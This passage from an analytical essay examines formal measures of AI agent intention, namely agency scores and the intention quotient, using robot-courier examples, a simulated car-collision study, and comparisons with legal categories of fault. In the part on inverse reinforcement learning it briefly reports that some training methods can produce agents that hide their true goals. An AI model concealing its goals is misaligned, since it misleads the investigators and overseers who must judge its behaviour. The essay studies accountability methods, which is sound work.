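The difference matters for a man who wins money if he throws two dice and gets anything except a double six. Mele and Paul Moser hold that the man has no control over whether his throw wins. Shepherd accepts that the man has a great deal of control, and compares him with a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. (Shepherd also gives 92 per cent for the dice, but the figure for fair dice is 35/36, or about 97 per cent.) Joshua Gert's example of a device that kills its victim with probability 0.92 supports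 Shepherd. Someone who sets off the device kills intentionally if the victim dies, even though they cannot change that probability.

In these examples, the agency score depends on which alternatives are in the comparison set. The man's score for making a winning throw is 0 if the set contains only different ways of throwing, but 35/36 if it also includes refusing to throw. Likewise, the killer can't change the odds once the device is running but could have left it alone, so the score is 0.92. Mele and Moser are right about how the dice fall, and Gert is right about the decision to start the device. It is still disputed whether reliable success is enough for control when the agent couldn't reliably have done the opposite.

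### Setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They want to describe how people could lose control of things they care about, such as the food supply, even if no AI system gained control of anything. They therefore ask whether someone is "in control" rather than whether they have control over a particular machine.

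Chin and colleagues' definition leaves out the lottery, because nobody can reliably win it without cheating, and the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The agency score for each is also close to 0 or exactly 0. The definition and the score differ on the vase, because Chin and colleagues count any goal that inaction would reliably achieve as a foregone conclusion. If the robot is allowed to stay at the depot, the vase survives without any effort, so keeping it intact is a foregone conclusion and breaking it is not, even though the agency score is 0.8 for both.

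They also separate the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to achieve that goal. The vandal is an entity and his robot is the system. An AI system can also count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. How reliable the system must be depends on context, so whether a success rate of 0.8 puts the vandal in control is a matter of judgement.

This definition includes goals, but it requires only the *ability* to set a goal and achieve it, so an agent can control an outcome without intending it. The courier could decide to break vases and would succeed as often as the vandal does. If a success rate of 0.8 is reliable enough to put the vandal in control, the courier is in control too, although she has never set that goal.

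## The intention quotient and the car collision study

The agency score doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a test for intention also has to use the agent's own policy. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare the probability that the agent's policy reaches an outcome with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in the comparison set achieves. If the agent makes the outcome almost as likely as it could, and its choices can affect that likelihood enough, they count this as evidence that it intends the outcome.

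### An agent that maximises the probability

They start with an ideal agent that has perfect information about its environment. If it intends an outcome, it should choose a policy that makes the outcome as likely as possible, so that

P(s) = H(s)

in every state s, where P(s) is the reach probability of the agent's own policy. The robot that drives fast down the short corridor meets this condition for "vase broken", because P and H are both 0.8 at the depot and in the short corridor, and both 0.1 in the long one. A robot that takes the long corridor fails at the depot, where its reach probability is only 0.1.

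The 2023 paper presents this as a necessary condition for intention. Cano Córdoba's thesis strengthens it to "if and only if", so that an ideal agent intends every outcome whose probability it maximises. The courier's robot is a counterexample to the stronger version, since it maximises the risk to the vase only because the fastest route is also the riskiest.

The rule comes from research that connects MDPs with BDI programs. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, prove that if a BDI agent chooses intentions and plans that maximise expected utility, its plans contain the same actions as the best policy for the MDP, as long as both break ties in the same way.

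Expected utility is the average total reward, which can differ from reach probability. The two are equal if the agent gets one point for reaching the outcome, however late it arrives, and nothing for anything else. With other rewards, the policy with the highest expected utility may be faster but less likely to reach the outcome.

Cano Córdoba's thesis bases its rule on a 2011 book by Simari and Parsons, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, which also covers how to extract intentions from a policy. In the 2006 paper, they do this by following the policy from the current state, assuming that every action has its most likely result, until the value of the states stops rising. They treat the state where this happens as the intention. For the courier's robot, the most likely path runs from the depot through the short corridor to "parcel delivered with the vase broken",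 so the procedure would assign the courier the same intention as the vandal.

### From a rule to a scale

Cano Córdoba gives several reasons why an agent can fall short of H even when it intends the outcome. Training may have stopped before the agent found the best policy. The agent may have several goals, as the vandal's robot would if the vandal also wanted to save the battery. Or it may have learned in a model that differs from the investigator's, such as a simulator in which slow driving broke more vases. Under the strict rule in the 2023 paper, even a reach probability of 0.79 instead of 0.80 would count as evidence of *non-intentional* behaviour.

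Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a scale, the intention quotient:

intention quotient at s = (P(s) − L(s)) / (H(s) − L(s))

The intention quotient is 1 if the agent makes the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if the agent makes it as unlikely as possible. At the depot, the quotient for breaking the vase is 1 for the fast drive, (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.14 for the slow drive, and 0 for the long corridor.

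Unlike the agency score, the quotient distinguishes an outcome from its opposite. Cano Córdoba proves that the quotient for avoiding an outcome is always 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. The slow robot has a quotient of 0.14 for breaking the vase and 0.86 for keeping it intact.

### Averages along a trace

An accident usually involves more than one decision, so the investigator needs a single figure for the whole trace. Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients of its states, weighted by the agency score of each state, so that decisions with little effect on the outcome count for little. Because agency times quotient is simply P(s) − L(s), we can write the weighted average as

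quotient along a trace = Σ (P(s) − L(s)) / Σ (H(s) − L(s))

where both sums run over the states of the trace. This form also deals with states such as "vase broken", where the agency score is 0 and the quotient on its own would be 0 divided by 0. Such a state adds nothing to either sum.

Take the trace depot, short corridor, vase broken, which either speed can produce.

| State | Agency score | P − L, fast robot | P − L, slow robot |
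|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Short corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The fast robot has a quotient of 1.3 / 1.3 = 1 along this trace, and the slow robot has 0.1 / 1.3, or about 0.08.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also calculate the *average agency*, the mean of the agency scores along the trace. In their study, they give a verdict only if this average is at least 0.5. They then find evidence of intentional behaviour if the intention quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25. In every other case, they report that there is not enough evidence.

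For the vase, the conclusion depends on whether the average agency includes the last state. If it does, the average is 1.3 / 3 = 0.43, and there is not enough evidence about either robot's intention. If it doesn't, the average is 1.3 / 2 = 0.65, and there is evidence that the fast robot intended to break the vase and that the slow one did not.

The 2023 paper is ambiguous about whether the average includes the outcome state. Its formal definition ends the trace in the outcome and averages over every state, but its car accident example describes the trace as the states "prior to the collision". Leaving out the last state makes more sense, because an outcome that has already happened always has an agency score of 0 and involves no decision.

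Cano Córdoba calls the study's thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil ones. But a standard of proof concerns the probability that the accused had the intention, and a quotient of 0.9 doesn't mean that this probability is 90 per cent. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 robots, 900 drive fast and have a quotient of 1, although only one of them belongs to a vandal. To match thresholds to a legal standard, someone would first have to measure the quotients of agents with known intentions.

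### Commitment

Many theories of intention hold that someone who intends an outcome sticks with it. Cano Córdoba cites Cohen and Levesque, who define intention through goals that an agent keeps until it believes it has achieved them or can't achieve them. The 2023 paper mentions only that one can read the quotient as a measure of commitment, but the 2025 thesis adds a definition. An agent is committed to an outcome along a trace s₁, …, sₙ if there is a position k such that, for every state sᵢ from sₖ onwards,

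if H(sᵢ) > δ_B and L(sᵢ) < 1 − δ_B, then the quotient at sᵢ is at least δ_I

Because the threshold δ_I is fairly high and δ_B is close to 0, the agent's quotient must stay high from some point on, except in states where the outcome has become almost impossible or almost certain. In those states, the agent may give up or turn to something else.

Taken literally, this definition makes every agent committed to every outcome that occurs, because k can be n, the last state of the trace. If the trace ends with a broken vase, L is 1 in that state, so the condition doesn't apply to it and there are no other states to check. Even the slow robot would then be committed to breaking the vase. One repair is to require at least one state from k onwards in which the outcome is still open and the agent has a real choice.

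With this repair, commitment can differ sharply from the average quotient. Suppose a robot makes four decisions before the vase breaks, all with the same agency score. If its quotients are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, high enough for a verdict of intention, but the robot isn't committed because it changed course at the end. If they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, low enough for a verdict of non-intention, but the robot is committed from its fourth decision on.

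Both cases can matter in an investigation. If an agent works towards an outcome until the last state and only then stops, Cano Córdoba considers this "too little and too late to exonerate the agent". The average quotient supports that judgement. It would miss an agent that decided late to cause harm, but the repaired definition of commitment could detect such an agent. The verdicts in the study use only the quotient and the average agency, and Cano Córdoba leaves using commitment in longer runs to future work.

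### A collision on a slippery road

In the study's accident, a car drives along a 60-metre street with a crosswalk. Part of the road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view of a pedestrian. She starts to cross, and the car hits her.

The MDP has about 120,000 states, which record the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed, and circumstances such as the truck. The speed is a whole number from 0 to 5 metres per second. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast. On a dry road, braking or accelerating changes the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second, at random, but on the slippery part either may have no effect. The pedestrian can move one metre in any direction or stand still. She tends to use the crosswalk and to keep out of the car's way.

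Along the actual trace, the car had an intention quotient of 0.73 and an average agency of 0.18. The car came fairly close to making the collision as likely as it could, but could do little to change the probability. Because its agency was well below 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues gave no verdict. The quotient was also slightly below the 0.75 needed for a verdict of intention, so more agency alone would not have been enough for that verdict.

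### Generating counterfactual scenarios

When the actual trace is inconclusive, the investigator adds counterfactual scenarios, which are variants of the trace with some circumstances changed. According to Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the purpose of these scenarios is to find out how the agent would have behaved in different situations.

An expert can propose the scenarios by asking, for example, what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, but this takes a lot of the expert's time. Alternatively, the expert can pick which circumstances to vary and a range for each, and a program can generate the scenarios. The method that needs the least expertise uses a measure of distance between states and accepts any trace that stays close to the actual one throughout. Some distances can be calculated from the MDP alone, but this is slow, and it can be hard to explain why two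 states count as close.

The study lets a program vary five circumstances.

| Circumstance | Actual trace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Slipperiness (1 means not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's hesitancy factor (1 means she ignores the car) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | Yes | Yes or no |

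Each scenario keeps the sequence of positions and speeds from the actual trace. (The 2023 paper calls the variables that change "integral" and the others "peripheral", while the thesis swaps the two terms.) A scenario is valid if it ends in the outcome and if, at every step, some action gives the next state a probability above 0. The printed formula for the distance method requires the actual trace, rather than the scenario, to end in the outcome, which is probably a misprint.

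The agent under investigation doesn't have to be able to produce the scenario itself. For example, a robot might always take the long corridor but drive fast if it ever found itself in the short one. It can never follow the trace from the depot to the short corridor to the broken vase, but we can still calculate its quotient in each of these states, using what it would do if it were there. The quotient is 0 at the depot, 1 in the short corridor and 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46 for the whole trace.

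Cano Córdoba and colleagues generated scenarios in batches of five and recalculated both averages after each batch. The table gives the means over five runs, with the actual trace included.

| Traces | Intention quotient | Average agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual trace) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, the intention quotient and the average agency both met their thresholds, so the verdict was "evidence of intentional behaviour". The quotient had already passed 0.75 after the first batch, so the other three batches were needed only to raise the average agency.

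The number of scenarios needed to reach a verdict may again depend on whether the average includes the last state. The charts on the poster by Cano Córdoba and colleagues show six states per trace. If the sixth is the collision, leaving it out would multiply every average agency by 6/5. The average for 11 traces would rise from 0.44 to 0.53, and the verdict would come after ten scenarios instead of twenty.

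### Three drivers

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared three cars on the same accident, using at most 100 traces per car. The thesis and the poster describe how they designed the cars.

| Car | What it was built to do | Traces | Quotient | Average agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
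| Reckless | Drive as fast as possible with little or no regard for the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | Drive safely | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The aggressive car is the one from the earlier analysis, where its figures were 0.84 and 0.50. The small difference presumably comes from random sampling.

The quotients ranked the cars as their designs would suggest. The scenarios mattered because the cars were hard to tell apart along the actual trace. Each car's reach probability must lie between L and H, so all three must be similar where the gap is small. In a scenario with high agency, the differences were obvious.

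The reckless car got no verdict, although its designers knew it wasn't trying to hit anyone. More scenarios would probably not have helped, since its quotient seemed to settle at about 0.53, and a "non-intentional" verdict requires a quotient of at most 0.25. A quotient of at most 0.25 for hitting the pedestrian is the same as one of at least 0.75 for avoiding her, so a car counts as non-intentional only if it behaves much as if it were trying to avoid the collision. A car that is indifferent to the pedestrian will often fall between the two thresholds.

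Cano Córdoba suggests reading a middling quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence, which fits this car. But "not enough evidence" is then a misleading label, because the 100 traces gave a fairly clear picture of how the car behaves. The result also depends heavily on the upper threshold. If a court set it at 0.5, the reckless car would count as having hit the pedestrian intentionally.

The study is a demonstration, and the thesis presents it as one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues wrote the cars' policies by hand and constructed the "actual" trace. It is still unknown whether the method works on a car that learned to drive by itself. To test this, someone would first have to translate the car's software, such as a neural network, into a policy for the MDP, at least in the states that matter.

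They also did not collect any human judgements. Cano Córdoba says that a more thorough validation would involve asking people how intentional the behaviour of different agents seems to them, and comparing their answers with the quotients. This would show whether the quotient matches what people perceive. A better test of whether it detects intention would use agents whose goals are known, with some of those goals hidden from the person calculating the quotients.

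### Adding scenarios until there is a verdict

An investigator who stops as soon as the figures pass a threshold can reach a verdict by luck. Suppose a car's quotient is 1 in 60 per cent of scenarios and 0 in the rest, with the same high agency in all of them. Its long-run average is 0.6, which is too low for a verdict of intention. If the investigator always used 100 scenarios, the average would reach 0.75 only about once in 800 investigations. But if the investigator checks after the first five, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least four of them have a quotient of 1, which would end the investigation with a verdict of intention.

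Luck probably wasn't a problem in the study, because the aggressive car's quotient varied little between runs. A more variable agent could easily be misjudged. Choosing the number of scenarios in advance would prevent this, but would take some extra computing time. The aggressive car's 21 traces took just over five minutes.

The ranges matter even more than the stopping rule. As the number of scenarios grows, the actual trace contributes less to the average agency, which approaches the average for the chosen ranges. If that average is above 0.5, the investigation will eventually pass the agency threshold, however little control the car had in the accident itself. If it is below 0.5, the investigation may never pass the threshold.

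According to Cano Córdoba, agency is high when the road is less slippery, the view is clear and the pedestrian pays little attention to the car. The actual accident happened on a slippery road with a blocked view. The scenarios that contribute most to a verdict are therefore among those least like the accident. With 21 traces, the actual trace contributes less than 5 per cent of the average quotient, or less than 2 per cent if the average across traces is weighted by agency a second time.

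This may be acceptable if the question is how the software generally drives. A car that heads for pedestrians whenever the road is dry is dangerous, and its manufacturer should answer for that. But this pattern is weaker evidence that the car caused this particular collision on purpose. An investigator could separate the two questions by reporting the figures for the actual trace alongside those for the scenarios.

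Cano Córdoba and colleagues also allow investigators to favour scenarios with high agency. They report sampling uniformly from the ranges in the study, but their figures are hard to reconcile with this. The reported averages imply that average agency was about 0.36 across the five scenarios in the first batch and about 0.57 across the fifteen in the later batches. Uniform sampling should give every batch the same expected average, and the runs varied too little for chance to be a likely explanation of the gap. Either the later batches favoured high agency, or the program calculated the average differently from the published definition.

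The requirement that every scenario end in the outcome excludes another kind of evidence, because no scenario can show the car passing a pedestrian safely. A driver who passes a hundred people on the pavement without swerving towards any of them gives good evidence that he isn't trying to hit anyone, but none of those journeys could be used. The scenarios in the study meet the requirement automatically, because the study defines a collision using only the positions of the car and the pedestrian, which the scenarios don't change.

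A collision trace can still show restraint in its early part, where the car has time to brake. The cautious car's quotient of 0.14 comes from these early states. Collision traces show less of an agent's restraint when the agent avoids dangerous situations, like the robot that always takes the long corridor but would drive fast in the short one.

### Is average agency a measure of confidence?

Cano Córdoba calls the average agency the "confidence level" of a verdict. The name is partly justified, because a minimum agency guards against the small errors that can distort a quotient when the agency score is close to 0. But confidence normally grows with the amount of evidence, and average agency doesn't. A single trace averaging 0.52 passes the threshold, while a thousand traces averaging 0.49 fail.

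Average agency can also fall when the evidence stays the same. If the log of the courier's trip continues for three more steps after the vase breaks, the trace has six states instead of three, and its average agency drops from 0.43 to 1.3 / 6 = 0.22. The robot made no further decisions about the vase, and its intention quotient is unchanged.

This can count against a careful robot. Suppose the robot takes the long corridor and the vase breaks anyway. Its agency scores are 0.7 at the depot and 0 afterwards, so the average is 0.23, or 0.35 without the last state. Its quotient is 0, the best possible, but its average agency is too low to conclude that it did not intend to break the vase. Choosing the long corridor reduced the risk to the vase, but it also lowered the average because the robot had no further influence there.

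Summing the agency scores instead of averaging them would solve these problems. The sum is 1.3 for the courier's trip whether or not the log continues, and it grows as the investigator examines more decisions. However, it also grows if the model divides one decision into ten shorter steps, so it isn't a count of independent pieces of evidence either.

A scenario with high agency doesn't necessarily help an investigator choose between explanations. Suppose the investigator could reach no verdict from the actual trip because the average agency, including the last state, was 0.43. The investigator could add a scenario with the vase at the edge of its shelf, where a fast drive always breaks it, or further back, where a fast drive never does, and leave the other risks the same. The vandal's robot can see the vase and chooses whatever is most likely to break it, while the courier's robot always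 drives fast.

| Scenario | Average agency | Quotient, vandal's robot | Quotient, courier's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase at the edge | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Vase further back | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |

With the vase at the edge, the agency scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Averaging these with the scores from the actual trip gives an agency of (1.3 + 1.7) / 6 = 0.5, so this one scenario is enough to conclude that both robots intended to break the vase. But both robots drive fast in it, as they did on the actual trip, so it provides no evidence about which of them wants the vase broken.

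With the vase further back, the vandal's robot slows down, because only a slow drive can still break the vase, with probability 0.2. The courier's robot drives fast as usual, and the vase is safe. This scenario separates the two owners completely, but its agency scores are only 0.2, 0.2 and 0. If the investigator adds it to the actual trip, the average agency falls to 0.28. The courier's weighted quotient falls only to 1.3 / 1.7 = 0.76, which is still above the threshold for intention. An investigator who favoured scenarios with high agency would probably not have considered this one.

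## Where the intention quotient goes wrong

The intention quotient can mislead even in ordinary cases. It is high when the agent makes the outcome almost as likely as it could, but the agent may have some other reason for its policy. It can also be low when the agent wants the outcome but something holds it back.

### Side effects that score 1

The courier's robot and the vandal's robot both have a quotient of 1 for breaking the vase, because both drive fast down the short corridor. They also have a quotient of 1 for every other outcome that the fast drive makes as likely as possible, such as arriving within five minutes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which is not one of her reasons.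 If donating is the only way to get these four results, her quotient is 1 for all of them, including the newsletter.

Michael Bratman, the philosopher whose theory of planning underlies BDI programs, describes two wartime bombers in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Both want to weaken the enemy, and their raids would do so equally. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also kill children. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while for Strategic Bomber they are a side effect.

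Suppose each bomber can bomb the school, bomb the plant or stay at base, and either raid is certain to kill the children. Then H is 1, L is 0, and both men have a quotient of 1 for the children's deaths. If we also calculate the quotient for "plant destroyed", Terror Bomber scores 0, so he wasn't after the plant. But Strategic Bomber scores 1 for both outcomes, so we can't tell from his scores whether he wanted the plant destroyed, the children dead or both.

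The bombers usually appear in debates about the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means to the same good end would be wrong. One can reject the doctrine and still accept that the two men intend different things. In the text that Information Philosopher quotes, Bratman is mainly interested in this psychological difference and doesn't assume that it has as much moral importance as the doctrine gives it.

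Di Nucci objects in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the story leaves out too much about the bombers' minds. It doesn't explain why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children if both men have the same beliefs about what each raid would achieve. Di Nucci adds in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the two men's circumstances may differ. The example of the courier and the vandal avoids these objections because they send the same robot through the same building and agree about every risk, so only their goals differ.

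The best defence of the quotient is that different goals eventually lead to different behaviour. Cano Córdoba argues that a driver who wanted to hit a pedestrian would wait until she was vulnerable, while a reckless driver would take no notice of where she was. This is right, but it helps only in situations where the two goals require different actions, as when the vase stands further back on its shelf. Finding such situations requires some idea of what the rival goals are, which the quotient's definition doesn't provide.

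### One policy, many goals

A single policy can be the best one for a whole range of goals, so the ambiguity extends beyond pairs like the courier and the vandal. If an owner assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute of the trip and a penalty of v to a broken vase, the expected penalty is 5 + 0.8v for the fast drive, 9 + 0.2v for the slow drive and 8 + 0.1v for the long corridor. A vandal has a negative v because he gains from the breakage.

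| Owner | Cost of a broken vase, v | Fast | Slow | Long corridor | Quotient of the cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | −20 | −11 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Indifferent courier | 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Fairly careful courier | 4 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 1 |
| Slightly more careful courier | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |

The fast drive is the optimal policy for every v below 30/7, or about 4.3. A courier who would give up four minutes to save the vase therefore gets the same quotient as a vandal who would give up twenty minutes to break it. A courier who would give up five minutes to save the vase values it only slightly more than the first courier does, but gets a quotient of 0, at the opposite end of the scale.

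Every policy is also optimal for at least one trivial goal. If an agent receives the same total reward whatever it does, no policy can do better than any other. So knowing that a policy is optimal for some goal doesn't tell us which one, unless we have already ruled out the alternatives.

This limits what an investigator can learn from *inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), a method for finding the reward function that best explains an agent's recorded behaviour. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest that it could help turn an agent with unknown workings into a policy they can analyse. It may well do that, since any reward that reproduces the behaviour is good enough for this purpose. But if the records show only fast drives, rewards with a v of −20, 0 or 4 explain them equally well. They also warn that some training methods produce agents that hide their true goals, which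 might mislead anyone trying to infer their rewards.

### Nine bad places for a parcel

A robot that ignores the vase can get a high quotient simply because most of its options are dangerous. Suppose the customer wants the parcel on a hall table that holds the vase and has ten free places. At nine of those places, the parcel would push the vase off. A robot that picks a place at random breaks the vase with probability 0.9. It could have made the breakage certain or impossible, so its agency score is 1 and its quotient is 0.9. By the thresholds of the collision study, a quotient this high is evidence of intentional behaviour.

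If only one of the ten places were dangerous, the same robot would have a quotient of 0.1. The investigator would then find evidence of non-intentional behaviour, as if the robot had been trying to protect the vase, even though it disregards the vase equally at both tables.

Cano Córdoba accepts that a random agent may happen to behave like an intentional one, and that a high quotient in a single state can have other explanations. But the robot at the hall table has a quotient of 0.9 at every table of this kind, so its score isn't luck, and averaging over a thousand tables wouldn't change it. Counting broken vases would be a slow way to find the mistake, because a vandal's robot breaks the vase every time and the indifferent robot breaks it nine times in ten. It takes 22 broken vases in a row to favour the vandal's robot by a factor of ten.

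An investigator could compare the robot's quotient with that of a robot choosing at random, since 0.9 is unremarkable if random choice also gives 0.9. But this benchmark depends on how the model lists the actions. If the model merged the nine dangerous places into one action, "put the parcel anywhere but the corner", there would be two actions, and choosing between them at random would give 0.5. By contrast, grouping equivalent actions doesn't change H or L, so it doesn't change the quotient of a robot whose behaviour stays the same.

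A better remedy is to vary the tables. If half have nine dangerous places and half have one, the indifferent robot averages 0.5, a vandal's robot 1 and a robot that protects the vase 0. The options must be balanced in this way because a high agency score is not enough on its own: the score is 1 at every one of these tables.

The reckless car's quotient of 0.53 in the collision study has the same problem. That car ignored the pedestrian, so its quotient depended on how often fast driving was dangerous in the chosen scenarios. It would have scored 1, like the courier's robot, on a street where the fastest driving was always the most dangerous, and it could have scored low on a street where driving fast usually got it past the pedestrian before she stepped out.

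### Goals that compete

An agent may want an outcome and still choose a policy that makes it fairly unlikely, because it also wants other things. Cano Córdoba allows for such trade-offs but assumes that an intentional agent's policy will be close to the best one for the outcome. How close depends on how much the agent cares about its other goals.

Suppose a speed camera in the short corridor triggers a 50-euro fine for the owner of any robot that drives fast. A vandal would pay 20 euros to see the vase broken, and each minute of the trip costs him 1 euro. The fast drive is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 − 50 = −39 euros to him, the slow drive 0.2 × 20 − 9 = −5, and the long corridor 0.1 × 20 − 8 = −6, so he sends the robot slowly down the short corridor.

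The robot chooses the slow drive, which takes a minute longer than the long corridor and is twice as likely to break the vase. An agent that cared only about time, fines and the vase would choose it only if it wanted the vase broken. Yet the robot's intention quotient is 0.14 at the depot and 0.08 along the trace that ends in a broken vase. If the average agency leaves out the last state, the investigator would find evidence of *non-intentional* behaviour.

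Removing the fast drive from the comparison set, on the grounds that it wasn't a realistic option for this vandal, would not let the investigator reach a verdict. H would be 0.2 and L would be 0.1, so his robot's quotient would rise to 1, but the agency score would fall to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.5. The investigator would also have to know about the vandal's aversion to fines before deciding what to exclude.

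Competing goals can also produce a middling score. Suppose the short corridor has no camera, and the robot can also drive through it at medium speed, which takes 6 minutes and breaks the vase with probability 0.5. The courier who counts a broken vase as 4 minutes counts this drive as 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, slightly less than the 8.2 for the fast drive. She switches to medium speed, and her robot's quotient falls from 1 to (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.57, although she cares about the vase as much as before. A vandal who feared that a fast drive would wreck his robot might also choose medium speed, and his robot's quotient would then be 0.57 too.

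A middling quotient therefore doesn't show that an agent is reckless. It may come from an agent that ignores the outcome, one that wants it but also wants something else, or one that would prefer to avoid it but won't sacrifice much to do so. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave the study of agents with several, possibly conflicting, intentions for future work.

### A car that reads 30 as 80

Cano Córdoba describes a car whose faulty perception confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so it accelerates to 80 where the limit is 30 km/h. The quotient may show evidence of intentional speeding there, although inspecting the car's beliefs could reveal that it is only trying to drive as fast as the limit allows.

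False beliefs can also hide an intention. Suppose the vandal's robot has a faulty map that shows the vase as most exposed to robots in the long corridor. The robot takes the long corridor in order to break the vase and gets a quotient of 0, the same as a robot doing its best to protect the vase.

Courts normally judge intention by what the accused believed. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 a person can be guilty of attempting an offence that was impossible in the circumstances. In the *Taaffe* case, somebody recruited a man to bring cannabis resin into the UK from Holland. The man thought he was carrying currency, and wrongly believed that importing currency was a crime. Because the court judged him on the facts as he believed them to be, it did not find him guilty.

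An investigator who knows the agent's beliefs can similarly calculate the quotient in the agent's own model. The car's model contains an 80 sign and a car that obeys it, so the quotient for speeding is 0. In the mistaken robot's model, the long corridor is the best place to break the vase, so the quotient is 1. This corrects both errors, but it requires information that the policy alone does not contain. The investigator would have to get that information from the camera's records, the stored map or some other part of the software.

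Even with correct beliefs, the quotient would fail in a case that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. If his plan was likely to succeed, his quotient for "uncle dies" could have been close to 1 throughout the drive. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to run anybody over. The quotient measures how well a policy serves an outcome, however it comes about, so we can't tell from it that this death was an accident.

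### What functional equivalence is good for

Cano Córdoba claims to offer only evidence of intention, and also replies that the car with faulty perception is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose, because the two behave the same way. Other road users face a systematic flaw, whatever its cause.

This is enough for some decisions. A regulator deciding whether the car may stay on the road needs to know that it will do 80 past every 30 sign, and can find out why later. The same holds for a court applying *strict liability*, under which proof of harm is sufficient without proof of fault. In these cases the quotient is a useful measure of how dangerous the policy is compared with the alternatives, although the reach probability would often be more informative.

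An engineer who has to repair the car also needs to know why it speeds. Better sign recognition would fix a car that misreads signs but not one that speeds on purpose, and a larger penalty for speeding might do nothing for a car that already believes it is obeying the limit. The two cars would also behave differently in new situations. For example, if the city began to transmit speed limits by radio, the car that misreads signs might slow down at once.

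Functional equivalence is also a poor basis for deciding how severely to treat the manufacturer. Ashton notes that intent can justify punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. If a camera fault counts as equivalent to malice, the method no longer separates intentional harm from negligence and accidents, which it was developed to do.

Some acts are wrong only because of the intention behind them. Ashton gives the example of *spoofing* in financial markets, placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade on them, to mislead others about supply or demand. An honest trading program may also cancel many orders, for instance because prices change. If its policy makes cancellation as likely as a spoofer's does, the two have the same quotient for "order cancelled", even though only the spoofer is acting unlawfully.

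### Four kinds of fault and one number

Criminal law's categories of fault depend on what a person aimed at, what they knew, how likely the harm was and whether anything justified the risk. Because these factors can vary separately, the law's ranking of the categories by seriousness doesn't justify placing intention at the top of the quotient's scale or, as Cano Córdoba suggests, recklessness and negligence in the middle.

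The US Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted at least in part, has four categories. As Ashton quotes it, a person causes a result *purposely* if doing so is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are "aware that it is practically certain" to follow from their conduct. Someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts *recklessly*. A person acts *negligently* if they should have noticed a risk, even if they were unaware of it.

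English lawyers call purpose *direct intention*. Their *oblique intention* roughly corresponds to what the Code calls knowledge, and covers side effects that were practically certain. Under the usual jury direction, which comes from the murder case *R v Woollin*, the jury may infer intention only if it is sure that the defendant's actions were virtually certain to cause death or serious injury and that the defendant realised this.

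All these categories can apply to people who send a robot fast down the short corridor.

| Who sends the robot | Probable category | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| The vandal | Purpose | 1 |
| A courier who knows that the vase is at the edge of its shelf, where a fast drive always breaks it | Knowledge | 1 |
| The courier who knows that the risk is 0.8 | Recklessness, unless something justifies the risk | 1 |
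| A courier who should have checked for fragile objects and didn't | Negligence | 1 |
| A courier who had no way of knowing about the vase | No fault | 1 |

If the parcel contained medicine that somebody needed within six minutes, the courier who knew the risk might not be reckless either, because recklessness under the Code depends partly on the purpose of the conduct. The quotient would still be 1. The quotient also doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is. Ashton remarks that a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is not the same as a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone.

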